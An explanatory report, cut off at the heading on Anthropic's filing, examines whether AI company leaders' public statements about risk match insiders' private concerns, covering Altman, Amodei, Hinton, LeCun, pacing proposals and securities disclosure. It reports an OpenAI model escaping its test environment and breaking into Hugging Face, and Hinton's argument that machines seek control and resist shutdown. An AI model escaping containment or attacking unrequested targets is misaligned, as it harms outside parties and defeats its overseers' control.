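# AI developers' public statements about risk and experts' private concerns

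## What would count as a gap between public statements and private concerns?

A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, builds the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field call these companies developers and their most capable general-purpose systems frontier models. The developers also supply much of what outsiders know about the models' dangers, because they run most of the tests, publish the results and brief governments. People disagree about whether the public can rely on these accounts. Some researchers hold that the companies describe the dangers more mildly in public than their own staff do in private. Others think the companies exaggerate the dangers, because a frightening product sounds powerful and because frightened legislators may write rules that suit the companies already in the lead.

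The best-known version of the first charge comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the learning systems behind today's AI. In July 2025 a podcast host asked him what the companies know and are not telling the public. Hinton replied that he thought many people in big companies "are downplaying the risks publicly", according to the transcript of One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He spoke warmly of Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who he thinks understands the risks and wants to act on them.

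The press report *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* (Kumar, 2025) differs slightly from the transcript. It quotes Hinton as saying "downplaying the risk publicly" and puts his praise of Hassabis after the charge, which makes Hassabis look like an exception. In the transcript the praise comes first, and Hassabis is an example of someone who understands. Hinton probably did mean that Hassabis is an exception, but he did not say that Hassabis is franker in public than other executives. He also did not name anyone who downplays the risks or describe a private remark that contradicts a public one. By then he had been out of Google for two years. His words are testimony from someone who knows many of the people concerned, but they are hard to check.

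Dan Hendrycks made a similar claim two years earlier. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in May 2023 released a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said people wrongly believed that there were only "a handful of doomers", when many would express concern privately. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people share a view but each assumes the others do not. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*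 aims partly to correct this by creating "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

Hendrycks had an interest in presenting the letter as a revelation, and he didn't say how many people were privately worried. Others saw the letter as advertising, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* treated it as possible hype. But the heads of three leading developers signed it, which put them on record from May 2023 as saying that AI might cause extinction, so nobody can accuse them of having hidden the possibility. If Hinton is right that people like them downplay the risk, they must do it in less obvious ways, such as in how likely they say the danger is, how often they bring it up, or which systems they are talking about.

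### Three separate gaps

"They say one thing and think another" can describe at least three situations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

One kind of gap occurs when a person says different things about risk in public and in private. For example, an engineer might tell her friends that a model frightens her but tell a conference that it is under control. The economist Timur Kuran called this general phenomenon preference falsification, in which people misstate what they want, and often what they know, because they feel social pressure. Showing this requires two statements by the same person about the same system at about the same time, since statements made ten years apart may only reflect a change of mind. Pressure can also lead people to overstate risk in public. A founder who privately expects AI to be ordinary software might tell a legislature that it could end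 the world, if that draws attention or money.

**The company's line and the staff's views.** A company's leaders and staff may disagree about risk even if all of them are sincere. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their newest internal models. Several employees of frontier companies said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. If so, those executives are mistaken rather than evasive, which is a different complaint from Hinton's. The companies conceded part of the point in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

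Insiders disagree about who is more worried. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the picture of complacent executives, unless senior researchers differ from top managers or the companies differ from one another. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly one in four AI workers said that their company overstated what its AI could do. Overstating ability is not quite the same as overstating danger, though a company does both when it advertises a model as too powerful to release.

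A gap can consist of **facts that the company has and the public does not**, such as a bad test result, the record of an incident, or knowledge of what an unreleased model can do. This kind of gap is very hard to detect from outside, but it is the easiest to settle once somebody opens the company's files, because a log or test result either exists or doesn't, whatever anyone believed. Mills's sources say that both Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than anything on sale. Leaving out facts can also make a model look more capable than it is, for instance when a company announces a striking result without saying how much human help the model needed. Some secrecy is defensible, since a full account of a security hole would help attackers.

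The host asked Hinton about this last kind of gap, between what the companies know and what the public knows, but Hinton talked about the candour of individuals. Much of the public argument also switches between the two.

### The model on sale and the models to come

Comparing two statements is misleading if they are about different dangers. Some harms from AI are already happening, such as fraud, fake videos and confidently wrong answers. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm short of human extinction, such as mass deaths. Existential risk is the chance of extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

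Risks differ in cause as well as size. In remarks that Fortune printed, Hinton distinguished the misuse of AI by bad actors, which he called "already here", from the risk of AI "itself becoming a bad actor". Specialists call the second risk misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The number is easy to repeat but conveys little unless the speaker says which outcome counts, by what date, and on what assumptions. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% in September 2026, he meant AI killing all humans within the next decade. Other people set no date, or estimate the risk on the assumption that someone has already built a machine far smarter than any human. One person may also hold two figures. In 2024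 Hinton put the risk above 50% on his own impression and at 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others. He gave both figures in public, so it would be odd to treat either as his private view.

The same honest person can make both a reassuring statement and an alarming one, as an invented case shows. Ruth works on safety at an AI developer and helps write its formal assessment of a model that has just gone on sale. After watching the tests, she puts the chance that this model causes a catastrophe during its year on the market at 1 in 10,000. She signs a document that says "our current model is low risk". That evening a friend asks for her p(doom). She thinks it 70% likely that some company, hers or another, will build AI far beyond human ability within ten years, and 20% likely that such a system, once built, would escape control and kill everyone. She multiplies the two, gets 14%, and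 tells her friend, "I put extinction above 10%."

Ruth's two statements are sincere and consistent. If her company released an equally safe model every year for ten years, the combined risk would be about 0.1%, so nearly all of her 14% comes from systems that nobody has built yet. Quoting the statements side by side would not show deceit. She would be deceiving people if, for example, she privately put the current model's risk at 2% and still signed off on it as "low". A company can also mislead a senator who asks about the next ten years by quoting her true statement about the current model.

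The 2023 letter was about "advanced, future AI systems", as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* puts it, so an executive who signed it did not contradict himself merely by continuing to sell a chatbot. Readers still hear the warning about future systems and the sales pitch for current ones at the same time. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call the technology "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

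Present and future are harder to separate than Ruth's calculations imply. "Current model" may mean the one customers use or a stronger one that only employees can reach, and a verdict on the customers' model is not evidence about the internal one. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A model may also help build its successors. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI developers, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. If they are right, a harmless model that speeds up work on a dangerous successor carries some of the successor's risk. It is not obvious how an assessment of one product should count that risk.

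### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and interviews | What a leader was willing to say to a given audience on a given date | The speaker picks the emphasis; press versions drop the hedges |
| System cards (a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards) | Which results the developer reported and what verdict it put its name to | The developer chooses the tests and the wording; "low" has no agreed number; the verdict covers one model |
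| Prospectuses (filings that a company makes before it first sells shares to the public) | Which dangers the company disclosed to investors, with legal liability for false statements | Lawyers list remote harms as protection against lawsuits, usually without probabilities |
| Anonymous interviews | That some insiders hold a view they will not sign | Readers cannot weigh the speaker's position or motives, or tell how many colleagues disagree |
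| Resignations | That a person cared enough to give something up | People leave for several reasons at once; sincerity does not make a forecast accurate |
| Surveys | How common a view is among those who answered | Few people answer; small changes of wording move the result; "AI expert" is an elastic term |
| Internal documents | What the company knew, and when | Leaks and lawsuits bring out a selection; a worst-case memo may not be anybody's settled view |

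Hinton's departure from Google shows how easily outsiders misread a resignation. In 2023 Roose reported, on Hinton's word, that he had quit to speak more freely. By 2025 Hinton was calling the story of the honest scientist who had to leave to tell the truth a "myth". He told One Decision that he had left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that only the exact timing had to do with a meeting at which he wanted to discuss the risks. Google had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked. He declined because he thought that anyone who takes a company's money ends up censoring himself. His departure therefore supports a weaker claim about self-censorship than the myth does. A resignation is better evidence of sincerity when it costs the speaker money, as it did for Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic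 whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

Surveys are often no more solid than stories. The headline figure in Mousicos's article is that 82% of AI workers have stayed silent about safety in meetings. But Movchan Agency, the private firm behind the survey, asked about any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so a worker who kept quiet about a chatbot that gets dates wrong would count towards the 82%. The figure also depends on whom the agency reached and whom it counted as an AI worker. Without those details, readers can infer little from it about frontier developers.

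*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is a much more careful study, but it also has limits. In mid-2024 its team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they report a response rate of 7.6%. That rate includes everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 responses they analysed come from about 4.3% of the people invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey gives little evidence about developers' staff. Only 3% named existential risk when asked for the one thing that most worried them, but Ruth, with her 14% estimate, might well have answered "misuse". A question about someone's largest worry and a question about a probability measure different things, so neither result refutes the other.

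### Why private belief is hard to observe

What experts say in private is not always what they believe. Someone confiding in an interviewer may care what the interviewer thinks. Colleagues may judge them too, and which opinions are approved of varies between workplaces. Researchers at the developers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encourage discussion of AI that improves itself. At universities, one doctoral student said, raising the subject risks getting a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". An academic may therefore hide a fear that would earn a company researcher respect.

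Social scientists can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hold a view they may not admit to. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, while the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% hold the sensitive view, and no individual has admitted to it. The method needs hundreds of respondents, randomly assigned to the two lists. It also assumes that people have a definite belief to conceal, which is doubtful about AI risk. Hinton told One Decision, "Nobody even knows how to think about what's gonna happen."

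The people who do speak are an unrepresentative sample, partly because of who joins the developers. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in powerful AI tend to leave universities for the developers, so a company's staff may be more alarmed, and more excited, than AI researchers in general for reasons that have nothing to do with secret knowledge. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. That could be because learning about safety makes people worry, or because worried people go and read about it.

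Selection continues after hiring, because some employees have more reason to speak out than others. Those frightened enough to resign have a reason to go public, while those with unvested shares have a reason to keep quiet. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to call a reporter. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed to talk, 10 of whom came through personal contacts and referrals. They state that the sample was not random and do not claim that it shows a consensus. Newspapers rarely give that much detail about their sources. Two dozen worried sources at two large companies are enough to show that serious alarm exists there, but a reader could not tell whether they spoke for a tenth of their colleagues or nearly all of them.

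## What do the leaders of AI companies say in public about the risks?

Leaders of the top AI companies disagree in public about whether AI could escape human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said for about a decade that AI might destroy humanity. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for much of that time, finds the idea ridiculous. Their statements are dated, so readers can check whether a leader's warnings softened as his company grew richer.

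### Sam Altman

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His best-known warning came in a January 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, a newsletter for investors. He said that the good case for AI was so good that anyone describing it sounds crazy, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", but he did not say that the bad case was likely or near. He went on to say, in a remark that people usually leave out when quoting him, that he was "more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short term", as AI Impacts records in *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*.

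OpenAI's official posts from early 2023 were about as blunt. *Planning for AGI and beyond* noted that some people in the field think the risks of AI smarter than humans are fictitious, but promised that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". In May 2023 Altman told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and suggested that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) mentioned "the possibility of existential risk", proposed an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and raised the idea of capping how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year.

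Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, at a hearing about staying ahead of China, and said that requiring government approval before companies release a model would be disastrous. That is hard to reconcile with the licensing he had suggested in 2023, and it is the clearest softening in his record. He had changed his mind about regulation, but OpenAI was still calling the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" in November 2025, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. It said that nobody should deploy such a system without "robust methods to align and control" it.

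In 2023 Sam Altman criticised an open letter that asked for a pause, saying that it lacked technical understanding. But in July 2026 he told the podcast Invest Like the Best that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Samaa TV reported in *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. His reason was that an experimental OpenAI model had escaped its secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called this the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". By 11 September 2026 he had told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other developers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

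On 30 November, Sam Altman wrote on X, "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In 2023 OpenAI had treated the safety of superintelligence as an open research problem, which implied that a solution would make it safe to build. In a company post that Mint quoted in *People must remain in control of future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

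*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes another sentence from the same post alongside the warning: "We believe it is imperative to continue building smarter AI." OpenAI also wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, as Republic World reported in *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. A company can hold both positions if it can tell in advance roughly where control would fail. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and left the details for later.

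His language softened and then hardened, but mostly about what to do about the risks. His description of the worst case hardly changed between "lights out" in 2023 and losing control of the future in 2026. None of these statements includes a probability, so his estimate could have doubled or halved without any visible change in what he said. He may also have raised the subject less often in the middle years, but checking that would take a nearly complete set of his speeches rather than a few famous quotations.

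### Dario Amodei

Amodei has put numbers on the danger, though they make his record look simpler than it is. In 2017, before he founded Anthropic, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he could see no reason in principle why advanced AI couldn't destroy humanity. At a conference the same year, he said that never building it frightened him too, because he doubted that civilisation would survive another century or two without it. In a podcast interview in October 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, on the scale of human civilisation, at 10–25%. In September 2025, he told an Axios event in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". According to Mint, he meant scenarios that could destabilise society, threaten humanity's existence or involve severe misuse.

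These figures cover much more than extinction, including wars and attacks in which humans use AI against one another, though people often repeat them as Amodei's odds of extinction. The 2025 figure is not clearly an increase, since it is at the top of the range he gave two years earlier.

In September 2026 he stopped giving a single probability. "I think there's some chance that things will go wrong," he told CNN, but "it's not all that high", according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. He said he used to quote one figure because it was an easy way to express himself. He now preferred to say that the chance of disaster is very low if the industry and the world take the right path, but could be higher than 10% if they take the wrong one.

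Suppose, as an invented example, that someone believes the world has a 60% chance of taking a careful path, with a 3% probability of catastrophe, and a 40% chance of taking a careless one, with a 40% probability of catastrophe. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 40%, or about 18%. This person can truthfully say the risk is "about 18%" or "very low, if we take the right path". The second statement will sound less alarming because it leaves out the chance of taking the careless path, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk.

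Amodei gave a reason for talking this way in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because people can change the risk by what they do. They can, but a risk that depends on choices can still have a probability. Road deaths depend on how people drive, and insurers still estimate how likely they are. "Not all that high" could mean 25% or 5%, so his public statements don't show whether his estimate fell in the year after the Axios event.

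Amodei did change what he asked for. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm that was no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

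Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei did not propose a halt, and he wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China throughout, partly by restricting exports of advanced chips, as The Indian Express explained in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

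He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. Slowing down in 2023 "made little sense", he wrote, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are informative, so an extra year or two is worth more now than it was then. Someone could coherently change policy for this reason without changing his view of the ultimate danger. But he doesn't explain here why he thinks the time gained in 2023 would have had no other use, such as writing laws.

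Critics who are more worried than Amodei think he has made it harder for others to speak plainly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" but advised readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. The blogger thezvi objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay amounts to saying that AI might kill everyone but that people should be careful not to say so too plainly or call for anything too costly. By September 2026, Amodei was himself calling for something costly.

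In an interview on 13 September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was asked for a message to a frightened person who uses Claude or ChatGPT at home. He replied that there were real dangers and that for too long the industry had lied to people about whether the technology had risks at all, because it wanted to present AI as positively as possible. He said Anthropic had never done this, but too much of the industry had. CBS quoted him in its headline, "For too long the industry lied" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, CBS News, 2026), and *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (Infobae, 2026) gives a fuller account of the interview.

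Amodei was accusing his competitors, since he exempted his own company, although Infobae's headline has him "admitting" that the risks were hidden. He didn't name a company or cite a false statement. Taken literally, the accusation fits executives who dismissed the danger better than it fits Altman or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Amodei may have meant the general tone of the industry's advertising and launches, in which case "lied" is a strong word.

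Amodei's optimism has drawn suspicion too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Amodei has to maintain that careful work can make the risks small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building dangerous technology to set a good example. Amodei comes close to agreeing that the strategy depends on this belief. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't tell whether this belief is his reason for running Anthropic or a result of running it, and he may not be able to tell either.

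### Leaders who are calmer, and one who changed the tone at Meta

In a 2018 book of interviews, Hassabis described himself as "in the middle" on existential risk and said that the problem of controlling advanced AI needed much more research. In January 2023 he told Time that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk all expressed support after Amodei's September essay.

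Musk is an example of why a leader's high estimate of the risk is a poor guide to how he will act. He signed the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause, and founded xAI within months. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20%, but said a good outcome was more likely. He might have thought a race was coming anyway and preferred to be in it, which is roughly what Amodei says about Anthropic.

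Microsoft's leaders describe human control as a condition of building AI. A Business Today headline quotes Satya Nadella, the chief executive, as saying that AI is "not worth pursuing" if it isn't under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's superintelligence team, promised in 2025 a "humanist superintelligence" built to serve people. In these statements, both men describe their aims, but neither says how likely he thinks it is that control will fail.

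Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most developers their chips. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, including his forecasts about jobs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2017 that drumming up doomsday scenarios was "pretty irresponsible". That remark long predates today's models, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

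LeCun has made the fullest case against worrying. AI Impacts records him saying in 2018 that intelligence does not make anyone want to rule the world, and that the urge is instead "correlated with testosterone". In 2019 he compared AI to early jet aircraft, which lost wings until engineers learned to build them better, and in 2023 he called the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown". iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026) reports that he wrote on 15 November 2026 that catastrophe scenarios are ridiculous to anyone who knows how the real world works, and that superintelligent AI will work for people within safeguards.

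In public, Geoffrey Hinton answers the point about testosterone by arguing that a system needs no lust for power to seek control, because control helps with nearly any other goal. He says a machine given almost any task will find that it can do it better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't create ambitions. He and Hinton disagree about whether ordinary goals are enough to make a system seek control, and whether engineers will be able to correct their mistakes after each accident, as they did with aircraft.

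On 22 November, one week after LeCun's post, Meta's current AI chief, Alexandr Wang, took nearly the opposite view in an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that "it is hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, according to Asianet Newsable's article *Meta AI Chief Warns Humanity About Risks of Rapid Superintelligence*. He thought the same of a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Wang was responding to a mathematician's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859. The mathematician had found the proof with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

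Wang accused his own industry of "lazy thinking" for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left to solve. The Free Press Journal noted in *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* that he did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he was criticising. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, mocked him for offering no concrete proposals. Wang replied that Meta had prioritised safety, delayed its model Muse for months and joined a voluntary safety accord.

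Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, said that the danger was overblown, and he has not changed his view. Meta's current AI chief says that it is hard to see how humans would keep control. The company's tone changed because a different person holds the role, and neither of them changed their mind.

### A limit with a number in it

Words like "pace", "limits" and "control" have no units, so it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise that uses them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a unit in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026.

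Developers begin by training a model to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. For each token in a test passage of N tokens, the tester looks up the probability p that the model had given to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (the sum of log p over all N tokens),

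and the perplexity is e to the power L, if the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

Pachocki measured how well the models predict OpenAI's own computer code. He gives a log-perplexity (lower is better) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Between 0.99 and 0.76, uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.1. The steps look tiny, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68–0.70, or about 2.0 tokens. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he writes,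 "and we may not be testing for them today."

He wants developers to agree on a level, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thinks AI could bring an "avalanche" of improvements in this basic training as soon as 2027, and that alignment work is unlikely to keep up. This is an unusually specific public worry for a senior scientist at a company that sells these models.

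The proposal has serious gaps, and Pachocki names several himself. Developers use different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains models make when they learn to reason step by step after basic training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, though the newer model was far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have restrained little of OpenAI's progress in those years.

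Pachocki has not yet set a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS observed in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) found no other developer agreeing to the plan. Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors can now see how far along it is. But the test text is private, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's calculations.

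### The same leader before different audiences

Altman's wording has varied slightly with his audience. In May 2023 he told the Senate that things could go "quite wrong", and within a week a post on OpenAI's website referred to "existential risk". The same post said the risks of the systems then on sale felt "commensurate with other Internet technologies". The post's two claims could both be true, because they were about different systems.

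In September 2026 Sam Altman addressed OpenAI's staff, the public on X and the United Nations Security Council. He told both his staff and the public that OpenAI was willing to slow down. The staff meeting was company-wide and Bloomberg reported on it, so this consistency is weak evidence that he says the same in private. On X he added that "when we talk about ‘pacing’, we do not mean ‘stopping’". He also said that OpenAI now wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, before some training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. Hindustan Times quoted these posts in *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*.

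At the UN, Altman said developers should not train AI systems at all unless they can make a strong case that the systems will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The newspaper paraphrased him, and he may have been talking only about the most powerful systems. Still, a rule for all such training is stricter than a practice that covers some of it. This difference is better evidence of a gap between a principle and a company's routine than of what Altman privately believes.

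Amodei's proposed remedies vary more than his descriptions of the danger. In June 2025, as Congress debated a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he called the ban "too blunt" in a New York Times opinion piece and asked for a national rule requiring developers to publish how they test their models (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). Three months later he put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Disclosure is a mild remedy for a danger of that size, but he may have thought it was the most Congress would pass, or that the public needed to see the evidence before accepting anything stronger. In February 2026 he told an Indian podcast that AI was like a tsunami already visible on the horizon while people explained it away as a trick of the light (Ta Nea, *Τσουνάμι που θα σαρώσει την ανθρωπότητα η Α.Ι*, 2026).

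Over one September weekend he wrote that misbehaving AI might take over the internet within a year, told CNN that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", and told CBS that nobody needed to panic that day. The three statements are consistent if he thinks the danger is serious, avoidable and some months away, but someone who saw only one of them would get a different impression of his view.

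AI company leaders may have changed their wording out of sincere concern. Altman and Amodei both cited the Hugging Face break-in, a real event that could reasonably frighten them. Altman's timing also supports this explanation, since he spoke about slowing down in July, before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew enormous attention. But the political mood had also changed by the autumn, and a leader responding only to that mood would have said many of the same things. Coxon claimed that executives soften their phrasing for the press, and the public record alone can't confirm or refute that.

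A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its concern about risk than its choice of words. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily measure either sacrifice, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

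Amodei recommended that developers wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but committed Anthropic to 14 days, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He may fully believe his own warning but expect competitors not to wait, or he may believe it only up to the point where acting on it would threaten Anthropic's lead.

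## What do AI companies tell investors about the risks?

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its owners. The prospectus's "Risk Factors" section covers what could cost a buyer money. Altman or Amodei can leave a qualification out of an interview with little consequence, but investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out something important. Shortly before Anthropic filed, The State of AI argued that extinction had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years. Anthropic's officers and directors would have to sign what they wrote about extinction in the prospectus.

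### What the law asks for

SEC rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. It must write in plain English and explain how each risk affects the company. Since 2020, a company whose risk section runs past 15 pages has also had to add a summary of no more than two pages. The SEC wanted this requirement to encourage shorter risk sections, but it has had little success.

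A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court told judges in 1988 to assess events that may never happen by weighing their probability against their magnitude. Under this test, even a small chance of something that would destroy the company can be material. Companies rarely state the probability, and the rules don't require them to.

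The rules are also about risk to the investment. A shareholder loses the same amount if AI kills everyone as if the company simply goes bankrupt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz jokes in his review of Anthropic's filing that if the company kills everyone, its stock and its bonds will "perform identically". A prospectus therefore tends to describe deaths in terms of the lawsuits, new regulations and lost customers they could cause, even when its writers care about the deaths.

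Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false statement of material fact in a registration statement. They can also sue if the company left out a fact that it had to include or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check.

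A hypothetical example shows why liability for omitted risks leads to long lists of warnings. A company sells $10 billion of shares, and the price falls by 40% after a kind of accident that its prospectus didn't mention. Buyers might claim up to $4 billion. Assuming they would win, if the company's lawyers had put the chance of such an accident at 1 in 1,000, omitting the warning had an expected cost of $4 million. At 1 in 100,000, the expected cost was still $40,000, which is probably more than it costs to write a paragraph. The lawyers include the warning in either case, so readers learn that somebody thought of the accident, but not whether management expects it.

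Warnings also help protect companies that make optimistic forecasts, because courts often dismiss claims that a forecast misled investors if it came with specific cautions. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

However, warning that something "could" happen doesn't always protect a company, because the warning may mislead investors if the thing has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on these grounds. Google had discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, exposed users' private data. In its next reports to investors, Alphabet still described such problems as hypothetical and said that its risks had not materially changed. A developer that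 knows its model has broken into another company's computers would take a similar risk if it told investors only that a model might do this.

### What Anthropic filed

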